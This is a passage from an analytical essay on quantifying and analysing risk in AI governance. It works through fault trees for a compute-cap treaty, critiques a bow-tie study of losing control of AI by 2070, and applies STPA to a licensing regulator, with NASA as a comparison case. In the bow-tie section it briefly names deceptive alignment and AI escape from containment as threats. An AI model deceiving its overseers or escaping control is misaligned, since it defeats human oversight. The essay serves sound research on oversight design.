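A 20% probability that inspection fails could be a frequency, meaning that inspectors would miss 20 of every 100 violations at declared sites. It could also be a degree of belief, meaning that the analyst sees one chance in five that the inspection method doesn't work at all. Both readings give the same chance of a miss for a single inspection, but they differ if a cheating party has to get past three. If each inspection has an independent 20% chance of missing the violation, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the doubt is about the method, the chance is still 20%, because repeating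 a useless test doesn't help. The analyst also has to specify whether the 20% applies to a visit, a violation or a year of the treaty.

### Counting past failures

Withdrawal from treaties is unusually well documented. The tree omits it because a party that leaves openly is not hiding anything, but withdrawal would end the inspections. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and 572 cases of one state leaving while others stayed, or 0.8% of ratifications. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They also report that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave.

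These figures are reassuring, but neither dataset could include the example treaty. Schmidt counts only exits that leave other parties bound, and the organisations that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study have at least three members. The 0.8% is not an annual rate, since a state that ratified a treaty in 2009 had little time to leave it by 2010. The exits are also not independent of each other. Only 222 of the 572 were the first from their treaty.

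Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison, and their record is much worse. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). START I expired in 2009, and New START then replaced the 2002 treaty on strategic weapons (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

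Two of these five treaties therefore ended in withdrawal. The five were in force for a combined 99 years or so, which gives a withdrawal rate of roughly 2% per treaty per year, or 18% over a decade. The ten-year figure is more than 20 times Schmidt's 0.8%, although the two cover different periods. With only two withdrawals, even a constant rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25% to 7% a year. More data will be slow to arrive. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

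Inspections can also stop while a treaty is in force, and a count of withdrawals would not include such cases. Under New START, the United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty remained in force for almost six more years.

The best figures on how often inspections that take place miss violations come from cases where somebody planted the violations or rechecked the findings. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements found that 59% did. Both results imply that inspectors miss around 90% of violations, far more than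 the 20% in the example.

Neither group closely resembles treaty inspectors, because airport screeners have seconds for each bag and the auditors had a reason to look away. But the same method of measurement would work for inspectors. The two states could let a referee run undeclared jobs at declared sites and count how often the inspectors notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations against people willing to join secret AI projects. The share of those approached who reported it would also be rare direct evidence of how well whistleblowing works.

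The failure rate of intelligence is harder to estimate, because a service knows which secret programmes it found but not how many it missed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests borrowing methods once used to find covert weapons programmes. Those methods have produced errors in both directions. Iraq hid much of a nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and in 2003 Western services believed Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

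There is a count of undeclared chips, but no estimate of the probability that a government is hiding a stock of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were about as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for 20 of the 58-day runs described earlier. A hidden stock is therefore possible, but the count is not evidence that any government has one.

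There is only a short record of whether AI companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and only 17% for protecting model weights. A company that kept a promise without publishing anything scored zero, so the true rate of broken promises may be lower. Breaking these promises also carried no penalty, so they are a poor guide to how often developers would ignore law (a).

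### Asking experts and forecasters

When no suitable record exists, analysts usually ask experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend training the experts to judge their own uncertainty, choosing a varied panel and using a formal procedure. In the Delphi method, for example, the experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers.

Some procedures also test the experts. In the "classical model" developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first give ranges for quantities that the organisers already know. Experts get more weight in the final estimate if their ranges contain the right answer about as often as they should, without being uselessly wide. Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 such studies and found that 227 of the 320 experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. Nobody has carried out inspections under an AI treaty, so the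 test questions would have to come from fields such as nuclear inspection, and a good score on those might not predict accuracy about AI treaties.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some were interested in using language models as simulated experts, which would be much cheaper. But the estimates would come from the same kind of system that the analysis is about, and there is little real-world data to check them against.

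Forecasting panels choose people for their record of accurate predictions instead of their specialist knowledge. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues reported that the median "superforecaster" put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. On a shorter-term question, the superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This suggests that a good forecasting record in politics or economics may not extend to AI, though a single question doesn't discredit either group.

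The workshop left open whether superforecasters can estimate the probabilities of technical steps in an AI risk scenario. Superforecasters are probably most useful for questions that will soon have an answer, such as whether an agency will finish this year's inspections on time. Each answer then adds to the panel's track record.

### Borrowing from human-reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have tables of human error rates. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) estimates that someone ticking off each item on a long written checklist will skip a given item about three times in 1,000. It also estimates that a second person who routinely checks the work from written instructions will miss an error about one time in ten. If the two people's errors are independent, an agency that processes filings this way might overlook a required item about three times in 10,000.

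These figures describe people who are trying to do the job. They suit the clerical steps in the licensing worksheet fairly well, and in a treaty they might apply to copying serial numbers into the chip register. They can't be used to estimate how often a minister overrules an inspector or a company hides a test result. A similar objection applies to S, H and M in the treaty's tree, because these events are choices, and a choice has no fixed probability when the party making it can respond to the safeguards.

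The handbook's treatment of dependence is more widely useful. If an error has probability p on its own and is highly dependent on an earlier one, its probability after the earlier error rises to (1 + p)/2. A checker who normally misses 10% of errors would then miss 55%, perhaps because the checker misread the same instruction as the person who made the error.

### The treaty tree with numbers

The following values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

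| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| S: the party uses smuggled chips | 0.1 |
| H: it uses an undeclared old stock | 0.2 |
| M: it misreports what a declared site is doing | 0.1 |
| V: site inspection fails to notice | 0.2 |
| I: intelligence services fail | 0.5 |
| W: whistleblowers fail | 0.6 |

Take each as the chance over the life of the treaty, and suppose for now that all six are independent. Misreporting escapes inspection with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. To find the chance that at least one route is open, the analyst subtracts the chance that all three are closed:

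1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.2944.

The probability that intelligence and whistleblowers both fail is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the probability of an undetected run is 0.2944 × 0.3, or about 0.088. Adding the probabilities of the three minimal cut sets instead gives 0.096, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once.

Halving V would take a great deal of diplomacy and new technology, and would lower the result only to 0.086. The effect is small because inspection affects only one of the routes, which already contributes little.

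Independence between I and W matters much more. Suppose that whistleblowing fails 90% of the time when intelligence fails, because the same secrecy defeats both, but only 30% of the time when intelligence succeeds. The individual probabilities are unchanged, with W still 0.6 overall, but the chance of an undetected run is now 0.2944 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.13, which is 50% higher than before.

The 90% is also a guess. Swain and Guttmann's rule for high dependence would replace it with 80%, for a result of about 0.12. Bayesian networks, which Touzet and colleagues recommend for such cases, include the shared cause in the model. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects and states how likely each effect is with and without the cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the secret project is under very tight security. If it is, intelligence fails 80% of the time and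 whistleblowing 90%. If it isn't, they fail 20% and 30% of the time. The overall probabilities of I and W are still 0.5 and 0.6, but both fail together with probability 0.39 instead of the 0.3 expected if they were independent, which makes the result about 0.115.

An analyst can also update a network like this with new evidence. If the analyst learns that intelligence has failed, the chance that security is tight rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that whistleblowing has also failed rises to 78%. However, the analyst needs five numbers instead of two for these two safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of possible pairwise correlations grows with the square of the number of parameters. The tree's six events form 15 pairs, and modelling all of them could add more uncertainty than it removes.

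### What a shared cause does to three barriers

The error grows as designers add safeguards. Suppose a regime has three barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Now suppose that a fifth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause, such as an evaluator on whom all three rely. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.02, and each barrier also fails on its own with probability 0.08. Ignoring a tiny overlap, the chance that all three fail is

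0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205.

That is about one in 50 instead of one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would lower the probability only to 0.02004. Halving the probability of the shared cause, for example by using a different evaluator for half of the cases, would lower it to about 0.0105.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, assumes that about 1% to 10% of sensor failures have a shared cause. Even 1% would roughly double the result here. No comparable figures exist for agencies and treaties, whose safeguards often share a budget, a minister and a small pool of specialists, so a shared fraction of one fifth may well be too low.

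### A one-in-eight chance of losing control

A bow-tie study from June 2026 quantifies every part of a much larger diagram, whose top event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The study estimates the probability of that event at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Relative to the estimate, this interval is far narrower than the one in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model of accidental nuclear war, even though such a war would involve machines and procedures that already exist.

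The calculation covers six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers. For deceptive alignment, the central estimates are a 20% chance that the threat arises and failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45% for its barriers. Multiplying them gives 2.7%. The other five threats work the same way, and the six results add up to 12.4%. To produce the interval, the study uses Monte Carlo simulation. It replaces each estimate with a range, such as 15% to 30% for the chance that deceptive alignment arises, then draws a random value from every range and repeats the calculation 1,000 times.

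The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each of its 23 inputs separately, so a pessimistic value for one barrier usually meets an optimistic value for another and the differences largely cancel. The total would be 30% with every input at the pessimistic end of its range and 4% with every input at the optimistic end. Real errors are likely to go in the same direction, since somebody who overrates one method of controlling AI will probably overrate the rest. The narrow interval therefore reflects the model's consistency and is a poor measure of how much anyone knows, however many times the simulation is run. In the study's own sensitivity test, varying just the six threat probabilities moves the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range that extends outside the interval.

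Assuming that the barriers fail independently also lowers the central estimate. If the barriers against each threat always failed together, the same central estimates would give 38%. Complete dependence is an extreme assumption, but some dependence is very likely, because "scalable alignment techniques" and limits on computing are each a barrier against three of the threats.

Many of the inputs also have little evidence behind them. The 60% failure rate for containing an AI rests partly on role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. For many other values, according to the appendix, no source gives the number directly. The study treats its result's agreement with expert estimates as somewhat encouraging, but it used several of the same estimates to choose its inputs.

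The study also appears to make a mistake when it reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and infers that mitigation would usually work. Its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the figure is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences. The low score is therefore not evidence that the barriers on the right of the diagram would work.

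### Whether to give numbers at all

Touzet and colleagues think AI risk modellers should quantify where they can. Numbers let a regulator compare scenarios, see which step of a scenario most needs a safeguard and state how confident it is. They also let an analyst check parts of a model against new data. The researchers don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Their argument for quantifying depends on making the dependencies explicit, which the June study did not do.

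Other analysts have declined to assign probabilities. Barrett and Baum assigned none in their fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe because many parameters were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. They thought the tree could still guide action and that somebody might add numbers later. Carlucci and co-authors, who applied systems-theoretic analysis to AI governance, would not even rank their hazards. According to Touzet and colleagues, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead show by test or measurement that a submarine meets fixed requirements. The Navy does allow probabilities in studies of new technology, such as those on the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

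The Navy's division of labour would suit an AI regime too. A government deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on inspectors or on whistleblower protection has to guess how likely each is to work, and writing the guesses down lets others dispute them. But such guesses are too uncertain to certify that a treaty is safe because the chance of cheating is below 10%. In the example, changing one unmeasured correlation raises that chance from 8.8% to 13%, which reverses the verdict.

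The workshop found no way to fully validate such models. Engineers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened. Participants also warned that adding detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios.

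They suggest some partial remedies. Experiments can test single steps, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Modellers can also record the evidence behind each assumption and revise the model when that evidence changes, instead of waiting for an annual review. For the treaty, discovering a smuggling ring should prompt a new estimate of S the same week.

### What poor numbers are good for

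Sensitivity analysis needs only rough inputs. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. The following results are for the treaty and assume independence.

| Change | Chance of an undetected run |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Halve V or M | 8.6% |
| Halve S | 7.7% |
| Halve H | 6.2% |
| Halve I or W | 4.4% |
| Add rented chips abroad, with probability 0.1 | 10.9% |

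The last row is the route missing from the original tree. Leaving it out changes the result about ten times as much as halving V, so the analyst may do better to look for missing routes than to refine the estimate for inspection.

Intelligence and whistleblowing rank first whatever the numbers are, because every cut set contains both, so halving the failure probability of either one halves the total. The order of inspection and the chip register depends on the numbers, because halving V reduces the total more than halving H whenever M × V is greater than H. If treaty inspectors missed 90% of violations, as the airport screeners and the Gujarat auditors roughly did, inspection would rank above the chip register if M exceeded just 0.22. The parties should therefore find out how easily a site can misreport its work before they decide that inspection matters little.

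Dependence can change even which item ranks first. Suppose again that whistleblowing fails 90% of the time when intelligence fails and 30% of the time when it succeeds. A reform that eliminated whistleblowing failures only in cases where intelligence succeeds would cut W from 0.6 to 0.45, but the chance of an undetected run would stay at 13%, because the extra whistleblowers would expose only runs that intelligence had already found. Money for whistleblowing should therefore go to the most secretive projects, where intelligence is most likely to fail, even if fewer people there come forward.

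Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models on which measure works best can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. Such agreement means less if the models share a structure. In the June study, licensing and access control had the smallest effect of the measures tested, but they appear as a barrier against only one of the six threats. Another analyst might reasonably have added them to several more, which would change the ranking.

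Bounds can be calculated without guessing at correlations. I fails 50% of the time, so I and W cannot both fail more often than that, and given their individual probabilities they must both fail at least 10% of the time. If the other events are independent, the chance of an undetected run is therefore between 2.9% and 14.7%, however closely intelligence and whistleblowing are linked. If nothing is known about any of the dependencies, the range is 0% to 40%. A government that would accept at most a 1% chance of undetected cheating can reject this design using the first range, provided it trusts the six probabilities. One that would accept up to 10% cannot decide without learning more about how often intelligence and whistleblowing fail together.

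## Systems-theoretic process analysis of a regulator

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with decisions, such as whether to suspend a licence, rather than with the chance that some safeguard fails, as the treaty calculations did. Most of a regulator's work consists of such decisions, so STPA is well suited to the licensing agency in the example regime.

The method has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and works out what could cause them.

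### Losses and hazards

Suppose the legislature wants to avoid two losses:

- L1: An attack or accident involving an AI model kills or injures many people.
- L2: People lose the benefits of a model that is safe to use.

Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: A model in public use can cause serious harm that its licence conditions do not prevent (L1).
- H2: Hospitals or other essential services lose a model they depend on and have no substitute (L1 and L2).

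Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the model is unsafe" doesn't specify what would make it unsafe. They also suggest stopping at seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H1 becomes a rule that no model in public use may be able to cause serious harm that its licence conditions do not prevent. If a model breaks that rule, a further constraint requires somebody to detect it and withdraw it. The constraints don't specify how to meet them, because choosing a solution this early could rule out better ones.

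Including H2 changes the analysis because suspending a licence would always look safe if the legislature had named only attacks as a loss. The analyst would then find only reasons to suspend sooner and more often.

### The control structure

The control structure records who can give orders to whom and what feedback each controller receives. Analysts usually draw it as a ladder, with commands running down and feedback running up. The table gives the same information.

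| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Agency | Laws, budget | Annual reports, hearings | Whether the agency is keeping up |
| Agency | Developer | Licences, conditions, suspensions | Applications, incident reports, inspectors' findings | What the model can do, and who relies on it |
| Developer | Model in use | Releases, updates, usage limits, cut-offs | Usage logs, tests, complaints | What users are doing with the model |

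An entry under "control actions" means only that the controller can give the order. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not imply that orders will be obeyed. The fourth step covers what happens if the developer ignores the agency.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that controllers at every level need a process model, though its content differs by level. The manager of an oil refinery has to know the condition of its safety equipment, while the head of the company needs a less detailed picture of all the refineries. Likewise, a legislature doesn't have to understand each AI model, but it has to know whether the agency can.

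The structure diagram already shows that, apart from what inspectors find, everything the agency knows about a model in use comes from its developer. This is a weakness because, according to a basic principle of systems theory that Leveson cites, no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a real case of restricted feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a good deal of confidential evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. An agency with only the published report would therefore have to take those conclusions largely on trust.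 A legislature could avoid this by giving the agency a right to the unredacted report.

### Four ways to get a suspension wrong

In the third step, the analyst goes through every control action and asks when it would create a hazard. There are four forms to check. For "suspend the licence", the results might look like this:

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agency leaves the licence in force while the model is helping users to design a pathogen | H1 |
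| Given when harmful | The agency suspends the model over a minor fault while hospitals depend on it | H2 |
| Too late, or out of order | The agency suspends weeks after attackers started using the model, or publishes its reasons before the developer has cut off access | H1 |
| Lifted too soon, or kept too long | The agency restores the licence before anyone has tested the repair, or withholds it after the repair has passed | H1, H2 |

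Each entry has to describe the actual situation and leave out what the agency believes. "The agency does not suspend because it thinks the model is harmless" mixes an unsafe action with a possible cause, and an analyst who writes that may not look for other causes.

STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst includes an entry even if existing safeguards might prevent the harm. For example, the analyst records the missing suspension even though the developer might block the dangerous users by itself. Leveson and Thomas say that the four forms are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. But this doesn't guarantee that the analyst will think of every situation that belongs under each form.

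### Tracing the causes

The fourth step explains how a competent agency could come to make each of these mistakes.

Missing feedback could stop the agency from suspending when it should. Suppose the law requires developers to report incidents, and a developer's lawyers read "incident" as harm that has already happened. The model answers dangerous questions about a pathogen, and the developer has this in its logs, but it files no report because nobody has been harmed yet. The agency hears nothing and assumes all is well. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that fall back on a default belief when feedback does not arrive. The legislature could define incidents to include dangerous answers and require a monthly report even when there is nothing to report, so that the agency would know to call if no report arrived.

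A wrong process model could lead to a harmful suspension. Suppose the developer's application described its AI model as a writing assistant, and hospitals have since built it into the software that schedules their emergency staff, but the agency hasn't updated its file. When researchers find that the model sometimes reveals other users' documents, the agency suspends it overnight. That would have been a reasonable order for a writing assistant, but here it leaves the hospitals without their emergency staff rotas.

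Leveson calls this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. In one of her examples, the designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to use the devices in children. The agency could guard against the problem by making developers report when an essential service starts to rely on a model, and by having the option of a partial suspension that spares those services.

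A suspension can come too late even if everyone meets their deadlines. If the outside evaluator has three weeks to report, the lawyers have two and the agency's head has one, the order can arrive six weeks after the first warning. An emergency order within 48 hours would rest on less evidence, so the agency would suspend more models that it should have left alone.

Conflicting authority could end a suspension too soon. The example regime has only one agency, but suppose the country also has a cybersecurity office that can order developers to fix their software. The licensing agency suspends a model because it helps with both hacking and pathogens. The cybersecurity office tests the repair for hacking and tells the developer it is satisfied. The developer takes this as permission and restores access while the licensing agency is still waiting for the biology results. The suspension could also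 last too long, if both repairs pass but each office waits for the other to announce its end.

A correct order can also fail in execution. The developer might shut its own website while a reseller goes on offering the same model under a separate contract. The agency, having issued its order, closes the case. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its command worked because it receives no feedback to the contrary. The flaw is easy to remedy here, since an official can try to use the model the next day.

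They recommend writing causes out as whole scenarios like these. An analyst who noted only "late report" or "vague definition" would produce something close to an FMEA and would miss how several ordinary facts combine.

### A nine-month review

Delay also affects decisions to grant a licence, where its size is easier to estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

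Suppose a developer tests a model and applies for a licence the same day, and the agency takes nine months to decide. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double 2.5 times during the review. The model may be among the best when the review begins, but by the end the best models could have time horizons about 5.7 times as long (2^2.5). METR's figure for the leading public models in November was up to 27 hours. Nine months of growth at the same rate would bring that to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

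The agency may have followed its procedure correctly, and its findings about the model itself may still be right because the weights it tested have not changed. But its information about everything around the model is out of date. It might refuse the licence because the model would give attackers an unusual advantage, although they can now get that advantage elsewhere. It might grant the licence because hospitals' defences held in January, although attackers can now combine the model with much better tools. Meanwhile, the developer may be using a far more capable model in-house while the agency's specialists are busy with the old one. If the licence then lasts a year, the evidence will be 21 months old when the licence expires, and the ratio would be 57 if the trend lasted that long.

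There is some dispute about what the measure captures. Most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. A longer horizon also does not necessarily mean greater danger. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the best models would improve by a factor of 2.4 during the review, enough to overturn a close decision.

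An agency that wanted its information to be out of date by no more than a factor of two would have to decide within 3.6 months of the tests. Leveson describes two other ways to cope with a slow control loop. One is to delegate to a lower level that gets its information sooner. The developer could be required to halt a release when its own tests cross a fixed limit, without waiting for the agency, although this gives the first decision to the party with the most to lose from a halt. The other is to predict what will have changed by the time of the decision. The agency could assess the model against the tools and rivals it expects to exist on that date, and attach conditions that take effect if those tools or rivals arrive early.

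Speed is also a problem at lower levels of the control structure. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to people operating AI systems. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent because an AI can act much faster than the person controlling it. They also list AI development outpacing regulation as one reason an operator may lack adequate safety rules.

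### Gaps and overlaps

The four forms apply to orders that somebody can give. Analysts use gap analysis to find safety requirements that nobody can meet. They list the requirements and, for each, look for a person or office with both the power to meet it and the information to know when to act.

| Requirement | Who has the power | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test a model after a major update | Agency | Developer |
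| Warn hospitals before suspending a model they use | Nobody in particular | Developer |
| Stop a reseller from offering a suspended model | Nobody | Developer |
| Change the compute threshold when it is out of date | Legislature | Agency |

The two columns have different names in every row. The first mismatch is fairly easy to fix, since the law could require developers to report major updates. The second needs somebody to take on the job, and the third needs a new legal power over resellers. For the last, the legislature could let the agency change the threshold itself, or at least require itself to vote on the agency's advice by a set date.

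Leveson adds that controllers may need resources as well as power and information, and that the analyst should consider the pressures on them. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one model has the power and information to withdraw it, but a legislature would be unwise to rely on the developer to do so when it would lose that revenue.

Gap analysis also finds requirements assigned to two controllers, which create coordination hazards because each controller may assume the other is doing the job. Leveson describes a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. An AI agency and a cybersecurity office could both leave a model's hacking abilities untested for the same reason.

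Two controllers may also give orders that are each sensible but dangerous in combination. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew obeyed the system and the other the controller. Leveson points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. In AI governance, a cybersecurity office might order a developer to keep detailed logs of dangerous conversations as evidence, while the licensing agency orders it to delete them so that nobody can steal them.

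Adding a second regulator is a common response to doubts about the first. This can help, for instance when the second has its own evaluators, but the law then has to state which regulator decides when they disagree and who lifts an order that both have signed.

### A treaty without a top controller

The ladder works for the agency because somebody has authority over each of the others. Under treaty (c), however, the two states have bound themselves, and nobody has the authority to order either of them to stop a training run.

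In Leveson and Thomas's diagrams, horizontal arrows can show information passing between controllers at the same level that do not control each other. The treaty's diagram therefore has two chains of control side by side, each running from a government through its agency to its developers. The arrows between the chains represent declarations, inspectors' findings and intelligence.

The states still influence each other. Each keeps to the cap partly because it expects the other to do so, and each can threaten to withdraw. But control in Leveson and Thomas's sense involves authority and supervision, which neither state has over the other. When a state withdraws from the treaty, it acts within its own control hierarchy by releasing its own developers from the cap. Withdrawal restrains the other state only if that state expects it and would rather avoid it.

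A treaty commission above both states could count chips and circulate reports, but it could not order a halt. If the diagram gave it an arrow marked "halt the run", the analyst would study what might delay the order and overlook that nobody can give it. Leveson and Thomas think that confusing control with feedback usually does little damage, because the problem turns up again at a later step. Including an authority that doesn't exist is more serious, because every later step would be based on it.

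All four forms apply to withdrawal. One state might stay in the treaty while the other trains in secret, or leave because of a false alarm. It might leave before asking for an explanation, or stay out after the other has returned to the cap. Each government's process model is also harder to keep accurate than an agency's, because each has to judge the other's intentions, including what the other thinks of it.

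Delay alone can make reciprocity go wrong. Suppose each state does whatever the other seemed to do the month before. State A wrongly concludes that State B broke the cap in January, so A breaks it in February. B retaliates in March, when A is complying again, and A retaliates in turn in April. The two could alternate breaking the cap indefinitely, although neither meant to cheat. Requiring each state to request clarification before responding would end the cycle, but it would also give a state that really was cheating perhaps another month, about half of the 58-day run in the earlier example.

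This use of the method is less settled than its application to the agency. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues list systems with no single controller among the cases their framework does not yet fully address.

### What the analyst still has to supply

STPA produces long lists of scenarios. If the agency has ten control actions, and the analyst finds two dangerous situations for each of the four forms of each action and three causes for each situation, the result is 240 scenarios. Leveson's team listed about 250 risks when it analysed a NASA safety programme.

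The method doesn't rank its results. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the loss each leads to, but in AI regulation most would lead to L1. Sorting them by what to do next is more useful. The agency can fix a vague definition of "incident" this month, check every year whether its specialists are leaving, and ask the legislature for powers it lacks.

The results also depend on the diagram. An analyst who leaves out cloud companies will not consider what happens if one mistakenly restores a suspended model. Reviewers from inside each organisation can correct some omissions, and the analyst can add to the diagram as the scenarios reveal missing feedback. But Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee that it finds everything.

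Finally, STPA does not produce probabilities. Analysts therefore do not have to guess how often a minister will overrule an inspector, but they cannot use STPA to settle some choices. For example, they can show a legislature that a 48-hour emergency order would prevent some late suspensions and cause some harmful ones, but they cannot estimate how many of each there would be.

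## What systems-theoretic analysis found at NASA and in drug and water regulation

The best-documented trial of STPA on an institution took place at NASA, after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to Leveson, the accident board found that the accident happened partly because the safety programme was not independent of the shuttle's programme manager. *Organizational Structure* quotes the board's call for a technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers of them. NASA then created the Independent Technical Authority, with help from veterans of the Navy's SUBSAFE programme.

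The chief engineer headed the authority and delegated much of its work to senior engineers called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a technical discipline. Others were responsible for a whole system and decided whether a project could depart from a requirement. "Trusted agents", who also worked on the projects, assisted the warrant holders.

NASA planned an early review of the new arrangement, and two teams looked for risks the review should cover. One used the usual method, in which risk specialists interview the people involved and discuss possible problems in meetings. The other, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used STPA and did not see the first team's results. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2005) note in *Modeling, analyzing, and engineering safety culture* that the MIT team worked for the chief engineer, so its client was also the main controller in its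 diagram.

### Who was responsible for what

The MIT team defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. From this it derived four general requirements, such as that staff must have a way to raise technical concerns about safety, and divided them into more detailed ones. It then went through NASA's plans to find out who had to meet each requirement. For instance, the chief engineer was responsible for keeping safety standards up to date, but four other groups were also involved.

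Under the plans, nobody was responsible for meeting some of the requirements. Engineers were supposed to take safety concerns to a warrant holder, but the plans included no way to complain about a warrant holder or about the authority itself. Nor was anyone assigned to make sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Other duties overlapped. NASA's headquarters safety office kept some standards, such as those for conducting hazard analyses, and the new authority took over others, but the division between them was unclear. The two offices could have issued conflicting standards, or each could have left a standard to the other.

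The team then applied STPA to each controller's decisions. A warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver or let waivers become routine. Reviews might also take so long that engineers worked around the warrant holder, so a more cautious review could reduce NASA's control.

The team found these problems using only the plans and some knowledge of NASA, before the new authority had suffered a failure. A draft law already assigns duties, so gap analysis is the easiest part of the exercise to repeat for an AI regulator. In the example regime, a developer's employee might think the outside evaluator is incompetent. If the agency passes all technical complaints to that evaluator for advice, the employee has the same problem as the NASA engineer.

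### A hundred risks or 250

NASA's team listed about 100 risks. The MIT team listed about 250, including all of NASA's, and Leveson thought the additional ones were as important as the rest.

She calls the comparison informal, and there are several reasons for caution. The MIT team analyzed a wider system that included NASA's administrator, Congress and the White House, although this explains only a small part of the difference. Many of its risks were closely related because people with similar duties can fail in similar ways, so it found fewer than 250 separate problems. It is also unclear whether NASA's team missed the other risks or considered and discarded them, which it had some reason to do because its job was to choose topics for a review. One check would be to compare both lists with an outside one, such as the 2005 audit by NASA's inspector general, *Risks Associated with NASA’s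 Plan for Technical Authority*.

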